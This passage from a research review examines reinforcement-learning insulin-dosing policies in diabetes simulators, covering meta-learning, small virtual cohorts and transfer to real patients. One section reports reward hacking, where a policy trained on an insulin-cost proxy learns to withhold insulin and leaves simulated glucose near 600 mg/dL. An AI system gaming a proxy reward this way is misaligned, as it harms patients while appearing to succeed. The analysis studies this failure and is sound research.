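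The MPC accounts for most of the safety. In the hardest test, the patients ate unannounced meals of 85 to 100 grams of carbohydrate, larger than any in training. With the adapted policy alone, they spent 10.3% of the time in hypoglycemia, and a fifth of the runs failed, meaning glucose went below 39 or above 400 mg/dL. With Meta-HyCPAP, they spent 0.1% of the time in hypoglycemia and no run failed. A few patients probably account for most of the hypoglycemia under the adapted policy alone, because the standard deviation of the time in hypoglycemia was more than twice the mean. An individually trained policy without MPC had no failed runs in the same test, so large meals alone do not explain the failures.

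It is less clear how much the meta-learning contributes. Lv and colleagues did not test the pooled policy before adaptation, which would show what the new data add, or a policy trained from scratch on the same six days, which would show what the other patients' data add. As written, the algorithm collects the six days of data using the pooled policy without the MPC. The scores measure only performance after adaptation, so they exclude any harm during those days.

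Lv and colleagues state that the training patients and the new patients do not overlap, but they do not list either group. Since the results cover ten adults, they may have repeated the experiment with different adults left out each time, or trained on patients from outside the ten. With only ten adults to divide, the number used for training could greatly affect the results.

### ARLPE: a summary of the patient

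A different approach gives the policy an explicit description of the patient. *ARLPE* (Yu, Guan and colleagues, 2023) trains a general policy together with an encoder, a network that condenses a patient's data into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The policy can then give different doses to patients with the same glucose reading. For a new patient, ARLPE also fine-tunes the policy and uses an active-learning module to search for the most informative experiences.

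The encoder is probabilistic, so its output can include the uncertainty in its estimate of the patient. In a simple example, correction factors in the training cohort average 40 mg/dL per unit with a standard deviation of 20, and each new observation measures the patient's own factor with an error of 30. If the true value is 112, as in child#003, and the observations average to that value, the best estimate is 74 after two observations and 106 after 25. A controller that used the estimate of 74 would give about 50% too much insulin. Early estimates lean towards the average training patient, which is dangerous for anyone much more sensitive to insulin.

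Yu and colleagues report that 25 glucose samples are enough to control a new patient. If these are consecutive five-minute readings, they cover about two hours, which is less than most insulin doses take to act fully. The encoder would then depend heavily on what it learned from earlier patients, unless the active-learning module spreads the samples out or chooses very informative doses.

The reported TIR is 98.63% for adults and 97.93% for adolescents, with no score for children. The abstract gives these figures for the two cohorts and mentions the new patient separately, so the figures may include patients used in training. They are also hard to compare with other results because TIR depends on the meals. In the study by Lv and colleagues, the same individually trained controller had a TIR of 97% with announced, moderate meals and 62% with large, unannounced ones. A score near 98% could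 therefore be due as much to easy meals as to successful adaptation.

Little further work seems to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diabetes Care* (Rathore, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with a light meta-learning routine, but it is a master's thesis and weak evidence by itself. *Meta-Learning in Biologically Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Personalized System Identification* (De Carli, Licini and colleagues) applies meta-learning to models of glucose and insulin, not to dosing policies.

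### How little thirty patients cover

Robotics researchers often use domain randomization, which draws new simulator parameters at the start of each training episode. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the resulting policy should work on a new system if the parameter range covers that system's true dynamics. The range is hard to choose because, according to *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a range that is too narrow may keep the policy from generalizing, and one that is too wide hurts performance. That study needed a range for only one parameter, whose value experts could estimate.

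No insulin controller of this kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Training on a list of simglucose patients is a coarse substitute, because the list can contain at most thirty fixed combinations of 26 parameters.

The coverage can be estimated. If a new patient comes from the same distribution as n training patients, the chance that a given parameter falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1). For ten patients this is 18%, and for thirty it is 6.5%. Over 26 independent parameters, the chance that at least one falls outside is

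1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^26

| Training patients | Chance that a new patient is outside the range on at least one parameter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% |
| 18 | 94% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 300 | 16% |

The true figures are probably lower, because real parameters are correlated. A policy can also handle a value slightly outside the range, and some parameters hardly affect dosing. But a patient inside every range may still be unlike any patient in the training group. For example, slow insulin absorption and fast stomach emptying may each be common in that group but never occur together.

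Combinations of parameters are a particular problem when all the training patients come from one age group. Ten patients can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, so with 26 parameters there are at least 17 directions in which they do not vary, and the policy gets no practice with those differences. Adding the other two age groups gives more variety, but some of it is differences between children and adults, which do not help to distinguish one adult from another.

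Small cohorts also make testing unreliable. Even if a policy works on all six test patients in a split like that of Frost and colleagues, it could still fail on up to 39% of patients in the wider population, at the 95% confidence level. With ten test patients, the limit is 26%. More random seeds or longer episodes do not lower these limits, because they add no new patients.

Studies of hospital records can use far more people. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained a policy on 5,228 patients, tested it on 920 others and externally validated it on a further 649. Despite the large training set, the margin by which the policy's estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' fell substantially, from 1.29 in the internal test to 0.39 in the external one.

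## How the gap between proxy and true reward varies from patient to patient

Warm starts, patient matching and pooled training change the policy or its training data but not the reward formula. If the formula is a poor stand-in for what the designers want, a policy may score well on this proxy reward while doing worse on the true one, a failure known as reward hacking. Three studies of reward hacking include a glucose task from the Michigan group's version of simglucose, and all three show a gap between proxy and true reward. How much that gap varies between patients has to be worked out mostly from the reward formulas.

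### Lower risk at a higher price

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable policies exploit a flawed proxy reward more. They trained policies on nine deliberately flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and blood glucose. For glucose, they varied the width and depth of the actor and critic networks, which they trained with soft actor-critic, as Fox and colleagues had done.

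The proxy reward was glycemic risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit caused by hypoglycemia and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Pan and colleagues reason that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment plan to the safest one.

Larger networks lowered the risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them. The true reward fell, but without the sudden collapse that Pan and colleagues found in some traffic and pandemic tasks, where a slightly larger network switched to a completely different strategy.

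The larger networks did better medically and failed only on the true reward, which measures the patient's costs. This is a strange standard because it includes visits for hypoglycemia but not the harm from hyperglycemia. A policy that never gave insulin would leave the patient untreated but get a nearly perfect true reward, because it would spend nothing on insulin and cause no overdoses.

### When extra insulin pays for itself

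Whether a safer policy also saves money depends on how much insulin the patient uses. The following calculation combines the two prices from the paper by Pan and colleagues with the total daily insulin (TDI) that Fox and colleagues list for each virtual patient. The calculation does not appear in the paper by Pan and colleagues.

Suppose one policy gives 10% more insulin than another but times it better, so that the patient has fewer emergencies. The extra insulin pays for itself if it prevents one visit every

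1350 / (0.32 × 0.1 × TDI) days

| Patient | TDI (units) | Extra insulin cost per day | Break-even: one visit prevented in | Net effect if it prevents one visit in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child#003 | 16.02 | $0.51 | about 2,630 days (7.2 years) | saves $0.84 a day |
| adult#005 | 68.32 | $2.19 | about 620 days (1.7 years) | costs $0.84 a day |

If the policy prevents one visit in 1,000 days, risk falls in both patients, so the proxy improves. But the true reward improves only for the child and gets worse for the adult. A designer who checked the proxy only on child#003 would conclude that lower risk and lower cost go together.

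The 10% and the 1,000 days are invented. The same change is also unlikely to prevent the same number of hospital visits in both patients. Child#003 is more sensitive to insulin and may have more emergencies to prevent, which would widen the difference. The ratio between the two break-even points is more reliable, because it equals the ratio of the patients' daily insulin, about 4.3, whatever insulin and hospital visits cost.

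### The same rewards with their roles reversed

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reuses the glucose task from the earlier study but swaps the two rewards. Its true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and its proxy favors cheap insulin. If the cost formula is the same in both studies, the earlier study's true reward became the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also uses the task and describes the proxy as expected patient cost and the true reward as the Magni risk.

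Laidlaw and colleagues first built a reference policy, which they call the base policy, by training a network to imitate a PID controller's doses. They then trained policies on the proxy, with and without a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The second column of the table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. These figures must be totals over an episode, since the risk at a single reading never exceeds a few hundred. The third column gives the totals divided by 5,760 steps, assuming that an episode lasts 20 days, like a training round in the Michigan study.

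| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Average risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | 104 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on differences in dosing | −73.4 | 12.7 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on differences in states and doses visited | −47.6 | 8.3 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | 7.5 |

An average risk of 104 corresponds to a constant glucose level near 600 mg/dL. The policy trained on the proxy alone had apparently learned to save money by giving very little insulin.

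A penalty on differences in dosing prevented this collapse, but even at the penalty's best setting, the policy did no better than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the penalty's weakness with a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy in each situation. These small differences add up until glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in states accounts for this drift, and training with it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

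Pan and colleagues do not name the virtual patient or patients in their paper, and Laidlaw and colleagues do not name them in their description of the glucose task. Both groups published code, which may show which patients they used. The omission matters because the damage from withholding insulin depends on the patient. Adolescent#002 is the only one of the 30 patients who stays below 1,000 mg/dL without any insulin. If the task keeps the Michigan limits and includes their termination penalty in the proxy, the cheapest policy gives adolescent#002 no insulin but still has to give the other 29 some.

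The incentive to use less insulin also varies. At $0.32 a unit, a full day's insulin costs about $5 for child#003 and $22 for adult#005. Cutting insulin by a tenth therefore raises the proxy reward more than four times as much for the adult as for the child.

### A penalty on the squared dose

A similar imbalance appears in a reward that its designers did not intend as a trap. Basu and colleagues designed it in 2023 on adult#009. It gives 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL, takes away 1 point when glucose is outside that zone and drifting further out, and subtracts

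0.1 × dose²

The subtraction is meant to keep insulin use low, because high doses could make the body less responsive to insulin. The subtraction could reach 2.5 points at the maximum dose of 5 units. The 2023 paper lists the use of a single patient as a limitation and says similar performance is expected on others.

In their 2026 study of patient matching, Basu and colleagues used the same formula for all three age groups. Their largest doses are 2.5 units for adults, 2 for adolescents and 1 for children, so the penalty is at most 0.625, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively before they normalize the reward to between 0 and 1. A linear normalization would hardly change these proportions, because the 100-point penalty for ending an episode makes up most of the reward's range in every group.

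Smaller bodies need smaller doses, so a lower maximum is reasonable. But because the penalty grows with the square of the dose, it falls much faster than the need for insulin. According to the correction factors, lowering glucose by 40 mg/dL takes 1.52 units in adult#005, 0.91 in child#005 and 0.36 in child#003. The corresponding penalties are 0.23, 0.083 and 0.013. For the same drop in glucose, adult#005 incurs 18 times the penalty of child#003, and the two children differ by a factor of more than six. Dividing each dose by the patient's daily insulin before squaring it would remove this difference.

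The formula is also poorly suited to its purpose. Splitting a dose into two equal doses halves the penalty, although the patient receives the same amount of insulin. Since a virtual patient's parameters never change, insulin resistance cannot develop in simglucose, so no experiment there can test whether the penalty prevents it.

Basu and colleagues judge the finished policies by episode length and time in the target zone, neither of which includes insulin use. The penalty therefore makes the training reward differ from the true one, and the difference is larger for adults. The practical effect is probably small, because a policy earns 10 points for a single step in the target zone and would rarely gain by withholding a useful correction to avoid a penalty of 0.23.

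### Correlation as a property of the patient

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. The correlation has to be positive over the situations and doses that occur under the reference policy. With R̃ for the proxy and R for the true reward, it is

r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ ]

where m̃ and m are the mean rewards under the reference policy, σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations, and E averages over everything the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on R̃ gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. (Pan and colleagues compared large networks with small ones, not with a reference policy, so their glucose result may or may not qualify.)

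The definition allows the two rewards to disagree completely in situations that the reference policy never reaches. This is realistic because designers choose a proxy that works for the behavior they are used to, and problems start when training leads the policy to behave differently.

The patient's parameters θ appear in neither reward formula, but they affect r because they determine the glucose levels that result from the reference policy's doses. In an invented example, a controller gives the basal rate at 139 mg/dL, three times that rate at 250 and nothing at 50. Two patients both spend 70% of the time at 139, but their glucose levels differ the rest of the time.

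| | Time at 250 mg/dL | Time at 50 mg/dL | Correlation of low insulin cost with low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 28% | 2% | about 0.6 |
| Patient B | 15% | 15% | about −0.3 |

Patient A's risk comes mostly from high glucose, when the controller gives a lot of insulin, so the moments when insulin cost is high are usually dangerous. Patient B's most dangerous moments come when the pump is off, so insulin cost is lowest then. Low insulin cost therefore meets the definition of a proxy for A but not for B, even though the controller and the two reward formulas are the same.

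Patient B is extreme but not absurd. In Zhang and colleagues' test of a shared controller, the worst fifth of the adolescents spent 16.9% of the time in hypoglycemia. A cost formula that includes emergency visits would also assign a high cost to low glucose, which would raise the correlation for B. The size of the increase depends on how the formula converts low glucose into expected visits.

Some direct evidence suggests that the correlation between proxy and true reward depends on the states a policy visits. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs, for a policy from the first 1% of training and for the one that scored highest on the proxy. It was lower for the trained policy, though still high. Only one of their four settings, a traffic task, had a negative correlation, so hacking occurred even where the two rewards mostly rose and fell together. These measurements compared different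 policies. Changing the patient also changes the states visited, so it should shift the correlation too, though this is an inference.

Measuring the correlation on a mixed cohort does not solve the problem. The covariance of the two rewards over several patients, each with the same amount of data, has two parts:

Cov(R̃, R) = average covariance within patients + covariance between the patients' mean rewards

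Pooling data across patients can reverse the correlation between insulin cost and risk. Insulin costs about $5 a day for child#003 and $22 for adult#005. In a hypothetical example, the child's average risk is 10 and the adult's is 6, and daily risk has a standard deviation of 2 in both. The standard deviation of daily cost is $0.50 for the child and $2 for the adult. Within each patient, cost and risk have a correlation of 0.6, so cheaper days tend to be safer. Over the pooled data, the correlation is about −0.6, because the child has lower costs but higher risk. The pooled figure would lead a designer to reject a proxy that meets the definition on both patients. With other numbers, pooling could make a bad proxy look good.

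The threshold for hacking also varies from patient to patient. Suppose a policy produces an average risk of 10 in each of two patients, while the reference policy produces 8 in the first and 14 in the second. By the definition, the policy is hacking the reward in the first patient and improving on the reference policy in the second.

### Whether the guarantee carries over

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to prove a lower bound on the true reward. Their theorem concerns a single environment with fixed dynamics, which in simglucose means a single patient. Writing θ wherever the patient enters gives

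ΔR(θ) ≥ (1/r(θ)) × [ ΔR̃(θ) − √((1 − r(θ)²) · χ²(θ)) ]

ΔR and ΔR̃ are the policy's gains over the reference policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations. χ² measures how much the policy's distribution of states and doses differs from the reference policy's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces states and doses that are rare under the reference policy.

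The theorem remains true for any patient with a positive r, but its conclusion can change completely. Suppose a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward and χ² is 2. If r is 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.43 standard deviations. If r is 0.5 on another patient and everything else is equal, the bound is −0.45, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation:

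ΔR ≥ r · ΔR̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔR̃²)

It gives 0.46 and −0.37 for the same two cases. The tighter mathematics does not rescue the second patient.

In practice, χ² would also change. Based on the correction factors, a policy that gives half a unit more than the reference policy lowers glucose by a further 56 mg/dL in child#003 and 13 mg/dL in adult#005. The same difference in dose therefore takes the child much further than the adult from the states that the reference policy visits. Scaling doses to the patient would reduce this effect.

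The theorem also requires that the policy never reach a situation the reference policy never reaches. In such situations, the data contain no information about how proxy and true reward are related, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues detected none in their glucose runs, though they caution that their detection network may have missed rare ones. A policy that meets this condition on one patient may violate it on a more sensitive one.

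Kwon and colleagues describe the safety guarantees of constrained training as distribution-dependent. The same applies here, because a bound calculated on adult#001 is established only for that patient.

The strength of the penalty has to suit the patient too. Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²

where J is the average proxy reward and the theory recommends λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²). With equal σ̃, a patient with r = 0.5 needs twice the λ of a patient with r = 0.9. The glucose results show how much error is tolerable. In thousands, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6, and the penalty on states and doses gave the following medians:

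| λ | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | −93.3 |
| 0.005 | −55.2 |
| 0.01 | −47.5 |
| 0.025 | −50.9 |
| 0.05 | −113.3 |

Judging by these five settings, doubling or halving the best λ did little harm. A value four or five times too small or too large produced a policy worse than the reference policy. A λ chosen on one patient could therefore work on many others but fail on one whose correlation or reward spread is very different.

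In this experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest true reward, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, a designer who has only the proxy could not do. Liu and colleagues instead fix the correlation r and train against the worst reward it allows. For glucose they chose r = 0.9, which gave the best worst-case score. This method protects against uncertainty about the reward, but the set of possible rewards still depends on the states that one reference policy visits under one set of dynamics. A new patient's true correlation can be well below 0.9, and the worst case would then be worse than the one the policy was trained for.

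In diabetes, unlike in many other problems, health risk can be calculated from ordinary sensor readings, and pumps record insulin. A clinic could therefore estimate r for a new patient from a few weeks of data on the existing controller, before trying the new policy. A negative or very low value would be a reason not to use a policy trained on that proxy. A high value would be a weaker reason to use one, because ΔR̃ and χ² depend on how the new policy behaves on this patient, and measuring them directly requires treating the patient with it.

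### Measuring the gap patient by patient

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, Laidlaw and colleagues varied the penalty, and Liu and colleagues varied the reward, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the patient. They show that a glucose policy can score better on a plausible proxy while getting worse by another standard, and that a suitable penalty can prevent this. The correlation between proxy and true reward can, by definition, differ between patients. Nobody has yet measured how much it differs among the thirty patients in simglucose, or whether the differences are large enough to change which policies are safe.

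The closest evidence from other studies is mildly reassuring. In the offline experiments by Emerson and colleagues, one algorithm had both the better total reward and the better time in range in adults, and another had both in children. Proxy and true reward therefore ranked the algorithms the same way in each group. These are group averages for two algorithms, with a reward that already tracks glucose closely, so they provide little evidence about individual patients or cost.

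An experimenter could first run one reference controller on all thirty patients and calculate r for each, which would require no training. If r were nearly the same for every patient, most of the concern about the correlation would disappear.

If r varied between patients, the next step would be to train a policy on the proxy for each patient and record how much true reward it loses compared with the reference policy. With five seeds per patient, as Laidlaw and colleagues used, this would take 150 training runs for the thirty patients. The results would show whether a low r predicts a large loss, and so whether r is useful as a warning. With only thirty patients, the correlation between r and the loss would have to exceed about 0.36 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect only a fairly clear relationship.

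## Whether the virtual cohort stands for real patients

In all the experiments so far, the virtual patients differ only in their parameters and meals, while real people also differ in ways that the simulator's equations leave out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the simulator, but this is weak evidence about whether a policy that transfers badly between virtual patients would also transfer badly between people. Better evidence comes from a controller that has run both in simulation and in daily use, and from glucose predictors moved between age groups.

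### What the 2008 acceptance covers

Developers used to test closed-loop controllers on animals before trying them on people. In 2008 UVA Health announced that the FDA had allowed human tests of an artificial pancreas based on simulation alone, which cut development time from several years to six months. Simulation replaced only the animal tests, and trials on people followed in Virginia, Padua and Montpellier. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) describes the new route as simulation, then clinical trials, then product.

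Good results in the simulator can therefore justify a supervised trial. They do not establish that people would reach the TIR measured in simulation, or that a policy's performance would drop as much when transferred between two people as between two virtual patients. The FDA's acceptance also concerned the original software, with its 300 virtual patients. Yamagata and colleagues call their simulator FDA-approved, but they used an open-source reimplementation with 30.

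Reinforcement learning also depends more on the simulator than older controllers do. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, by researchers at the closed-loop company Diabeloop, argues that a simple controller is fairly robust to a simulator's errors, while a flexible policy trained by trial and error can overfit them. The paper's example is an earlier policy that gave little basal insulin while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL after a meal. That policy had trained on the Hovorka model, in which glucose always returns to a steady level after a meal, so waiting did little harm in training. In a real person, the same behaviour could cause lasting hyperglycemia.

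### What the equations leave out

Because a simglucose patient's parameters never change, a policy that suits the patient today will suit the patient next month. A real person's response to insulin shifts with exercise, sleep and stress, so even a policy trained on one person would face something like a cohort shift. Alzahrani (2026), in *Generalizing CGM Sensor-Based Glucose Prediction across Age Cohorts Using LSTM Models*, writes that the licensed simulator also omits unreported behaviour and sensor artifacts.

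The differences between virtual patients are also partly assumed. The developers kept the same spread of parameters for every age group, so the variation among virtual children depends on data from healthy adults. That variation affects how hard it is to move a policy from one virtual child to another. Dalla Man and colleagues describe their virtual patients by weight, insulin need, carbohydrate ratio and fasting glucose, but not by sex or ethnicity, so experimenters cannot use the cohort to check whether a policy trained mostly on men also works for women.

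The simulator's most serious weakness for safety research is how it models hypoglycemia. Dalla Man and colleagues found that the 2008 equations describe low glucose poorly because they don't account for insulin acting more strongly in people with type 1 diabetes once glucose falls below a certain level. The 2008 version also lacks glucagon's opposing effect, so it is hard to tell whether lows in simglucose are too deep or too shallow. Even the corrected equations rest on data from 32 people whose glucose fell to 50 mg/dL, but no lower, under controlled conditions. The Michigan group's catastrophic failures, with glucose below 5 mg/dL, are far outside that range. They reasonably suggest that a policy overdoses, but they can't be used to estimate how often a person would come to harm.

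Absolute numbers from simglucose can be far from those of real patients. Yamagata and colleagues simulated a conventional basal and bolus treatment, with the settings that simglucose supplies for each patient, and ended the day if glucose went below 20 or above 600 mg/dL. Child#001 completed only 30% of the days. Real children on ordinary treatment do not reach such extremes on most days. The virtual child could not eat to correct low glucose, which Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and its meals came from the same distribution as an adult's.

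### Newer virtual patients, and a million of them

The 2013 simulator corrected both omissions and added a check for implausible patients. A virtual patient passes only if its glucose settles above 300 mg/dL without insulin and its combination of parameters is not too unusual. Adolescent#002 might not pass, since the Michigan results show only that this patient's untreated glucose is between 180 and 1,000 mg/dL.

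The new patients also need less insulin. Multiplying the mean weight in each group by the mean insulin per kilogram gives about 42 units a day for adults, 34 for adolescents and 16 for children, compared with 54, 41 and 23 in simglucose. Part of the difference may come from how each version calculates daily insulin. Even so, changing versions could by itself create a cohort shift for a policy that doses in fixed units.

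A later version lets insulin sensitivity vary over the day, so that it can simulate full days instead of single meals.

Ritschel, Reenberg and Jørgensen (2022) simulated a much larger population in *Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Treatments*. They ran a million participants for 52 weeks in each of two models, one based on Hovorka's equations and the other on the UVA/Padova ones. They added random disturbances to plasma glucose and noise to the sensor readings, and varied meals by weekday, holiday and season. Both sets of simulations together took 2 hours and 9 minutes. The controller was a simple one related to PID, not a learned policy.

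Simulating this many patients helps most with rare failures. A controller that fails on none of thirty randomly drawn patients could still fail on about 10% of the population, by the usual 95% bound. If it fails on none of a million, the bound is three in a million. This speed would also make it practical to train on newly drawn patients in every episode, which no insulin study seems to have tried.

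But the bound applies only to the simulated population. Ritschel and colleagues drew parameters from normal distributions with published means and variances. Means and variances do not determine which values occur together in one person, so a million draws can include many combinations that no person has and miss some that are common. Random disturbances to glucose also differ from a lasting change, such as an illness that raises insulin needs for three days.

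Testing a controller on two models partly addresses such errors, because it can reveal a policy that works only on the equations it was tuned on. Such a policy would be a poor candidate for use in people, however many virtual participants it had worked for. Ritschel and colleagues tuned their controller on noise-free simulations of the Hovorka-based model and then tested it on both models.

### One controller in people and in simulation

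Diabeloop's researchers had records from 100 people who used the company's closed-loop system in daily life for an average of 284 days each. For comparison, they ran the existing controller in a simulator.

| Measure | 100 users | Virtual patients |
|---|---|---|
| TIR (%) | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL (%) | 30.3 | 26.5 |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 160.8 | 156.6 |

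The virtual patients' mean TIR was within two points of the real users', but the virtual patients spent nearly three times as long in hypoglycemia. Real users can eat when they feel low, which would explain much of the difference. The comparison is loose because the meals were not matched, the records include some manual dosing, and users who share their data may manage their diabetes better than most. The standard deviation of TIR was 9.9 points among the users and 8.0 in simulation, so real patients may vary more than virtual ones.

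Matching averages also do not prove that virtual patients respond to a different controller as people would. The researchers trained a policy on the users' records and ran it in the simulator, where TIR rose from 69.9% to 74.4% and hypoglycemia fell from 3.6% to 2.7%. A standard formula still set the meal boluses and a safety rule stopped insulin when glucose was about to fall too low, but the learned part evidently worked for the virtual patients too. The study did not test whether a policy trained on virtual patients works on people, which is what clinics would need.

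### Adult glucose predictors on younger patients

Moving glucose predictors between age groups is one of the few transfer tests that researchers can run both in simulation and on real patients' data. A predictor can be tested on readings that have already been recorded, whereas trying an adult's dosing policy on a real child would be unsafe.

Alzahrani used a licensed version of the UVA/Padova simulator with eleven virtual patients per age group. A recurrent network received an hour of glucose readings and predicted the value one minute later. The table gives the mean absolute error in mg/dL.

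| Trained on | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1.54 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
| Adolescents | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Adults | 5.74 | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| Adults, then fine-tuned on the group tested | 3.03 | 3.02 | – |

The predictor trained on adults did much worse on younger patients, while the one trained on children did well on adults. Alzahrani attributes this difference to the children's more variable metabolism, which gives the network a wider range of patterns to learn from.

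Age-related physiology is probably only part of the explanation. The predictor trained on adolescents was more accurate on children than the one trained on children, so matching the age group did not ensure the best accuracy. The adults' glucose was above 180 mg/dL only 5% of the time and never above 250, so the network trained on them saw few of the high values common in children. The meals also widened the gap, because every patient ate 280 grams of carbohydrate a day, which is 9.2 grams per kilogram for the average child and 3.8 for the average adult. Dalla Man and colleagues found that glucose was similar in all three age groups when patients received the same carbohydrate per kilogram.

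The errors are also large for a one-minute forecast. The children's glucose typically changed by about 40 mg/dL over an hour, or 0.7 mg/dL a minute. A forecast of no change would probably be off by about 1 mg/dL, far less than 5.74.

In the study of real patients, a network predicted young patients' glucose better when it was first trained on adults, which seems to point the other way. Zghal, Cremona and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, used data from 84 pump users aged 12 to 17 and 380 adult pump users. They trained the network on the adults, then on all the young patients except the one to be tested, and finally on the first 70% of that patient's own ten days. They tested it on the last 20%. Its inputs included glucose, insulin, carbohydrate, heart rate and steps. The root-mean-square error averaged 19.61 mg/dL for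 predictions 30 minutes ahead.

The two findings are compatible. Alzahrani's figure of 5.74 is for an adult predictor used on children as it stands. Zghal and colleagues never tested their adult network in that state, because they always adapted it twice first. Where Alzahrani did adapt the adult predictor, by retraining only its last layer, the error on children fell by almost half. An adult network can thus be a poor substitute for a child's and still be a good place to start training one, much as borrowed dosing policies were in the Michigan study. (The two errors themselves are not comparable, since the forecasts differ in length and the measures differ too.)

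Zghal and colleagues give detailed scores only for the version that used the adult data, so it is less clear how much that data contributed. Their study also included no one under 12, while the largest loss in simulation was on children with a mean age of about five.

The network had trouble forecasting low glucose in both kinds of data. Among the real patients with closed-loop pumps, 1.98% of the 30-minute forecasts were in the target range when the patient was hypoglycemic. These patients spent 2.35% of their time below 70 mg/dL over the whole study. If the test days were typical, the network missed most of the hypoglycemia at that horizon, although Zghal and colleagues describe such misses as infrequent. At ten minutes, only 0.32% of the forecasts were misses of this kind.

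De Carli and colleagues found a similar weakness in their 2026 meta-learned predictor, which they tested on 100 virtual adults whose insulin sensitivity varied over the day. The network forecast three whole days from the planned insulin and meals, without sensor corrections, with a median error of 21.5 mg/dL. But it tended to overestimate glucose during short lows, and its forecasts briefly rose after an insulin bolus. De Carli and colleagues point out that lows are rare in the training data and hardly affect the average error. Zghal and colleagues partly explain their own result the same way.

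All 100 adults contributed data to the meta-learned predictor's shared starting network, which then trained further on each adult's own records, so the results do not show how well the method works on new patients. As De Carli and colleagues describe it, the first stage is ordinary training on pooled data, so the procedure resembles the one Zghal and colleagues used. In the simulator, too, starting from pooled data gave lower errors than training on each patient alone.

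### Scoring a policy that has never dosed anyone

Dosing policies are harder to check on real data, because the records contain only what happened after the doses that patients actually received. Diabeloop's researchers used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate what TIR a new policy π would have achieved. Each record consists of a situation s, the dose a that the pump gave, and the next situation s′. A network Q learns to satisfy

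Q(s, a) = c(s) + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where c is 1 if glucose is in range and 0 otherwise. The real dose a accounts for one step, and from then on the network assumes the doses that the new policy would choose. It can do this because other records contain similar situations in which the pump gave similar doses. Q is then the discounted number of future steps in range, and multiplying it by 1 − γ turns it into a share of time. With γ = 0.99, a Q of 70 means an estimated TIR of 70%.

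The method depends on the overlap between old and new doses. If the new policy gives six units per hour in a situation where the old controller never gave more than two, no record contains the outcome, and the estimate is an extrapolation. The estimate also starts from situations the old controller produced and gives most weight to roughly the next eight hours, so it may miss a slow drift into states the old controller avoided.

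Diabeloop's researchers cite earlier work in which the method ranked policies well but got their values wrong. Their own personalized policies raised TIR by an estimated one percentage point on average. They kept separate stretches of each person's data for training, estimation, selection and testing, which guards against overfitting but not against errors in the method itself. Given how far off some of the estimates by Frost and colleagues were, a gain of one point could easily be due to such errors.

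The policy in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* lost most of its estimated advantage over clinicians in external validation on a second set of real patients. The policy may have suited the new patients less well, or the clinicians treating them may have been better, since the advantage is the difference between the policy's estimated performance and the clinicians'.

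### From virtual patients to people

How well a simulated failure predicts failure in real patients depends on its cause. Overdoses from a badly scaled policy would very probably occur in real patients too, because their insulin needs vary more than those of the virtual adults. The daily insulin of Diabeloop's users averaged 44 units with a standard deviation of 18, so a user one standard deviation above the mean took 2.4 times as much as a user one standard deviation below it. The ten adults in simglucose differ by a factor of two at most.

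Poor timing would probably carry over to real patients as well, because people differ in how fast they absorb insulin and food, though the size of the loss could be quite different. The failure on adolescent#002, however, came from a termination penalty used in training, and nobody would train a policy on a person that way. The failure is a reason to design rewards carefully, but it doesn't imply that some real adolescents would get no insulin.

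Success in simulation predicts less than failure does. A policy that works on all thirty patients without retraining has been tested on only thirty fixed sets of parameters, under equations that it may have learned to exploit. Diabeloop's researchers treat good results in simulation as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right for average control. But a controller may not need good simulated results on hypoglycemia, since the virtual patients had more of it than real users of the same controller.

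A stricter test would be to fit a virtual patient to each of several dozen people, run the same controller on the people and their virtual patients, and check whether it performs worst on the same individuals. If it did, researchers could use the simulator to predict which patients a controller will work poorly for. No reinforcement-learning study of insulin dosing seems to have done this.
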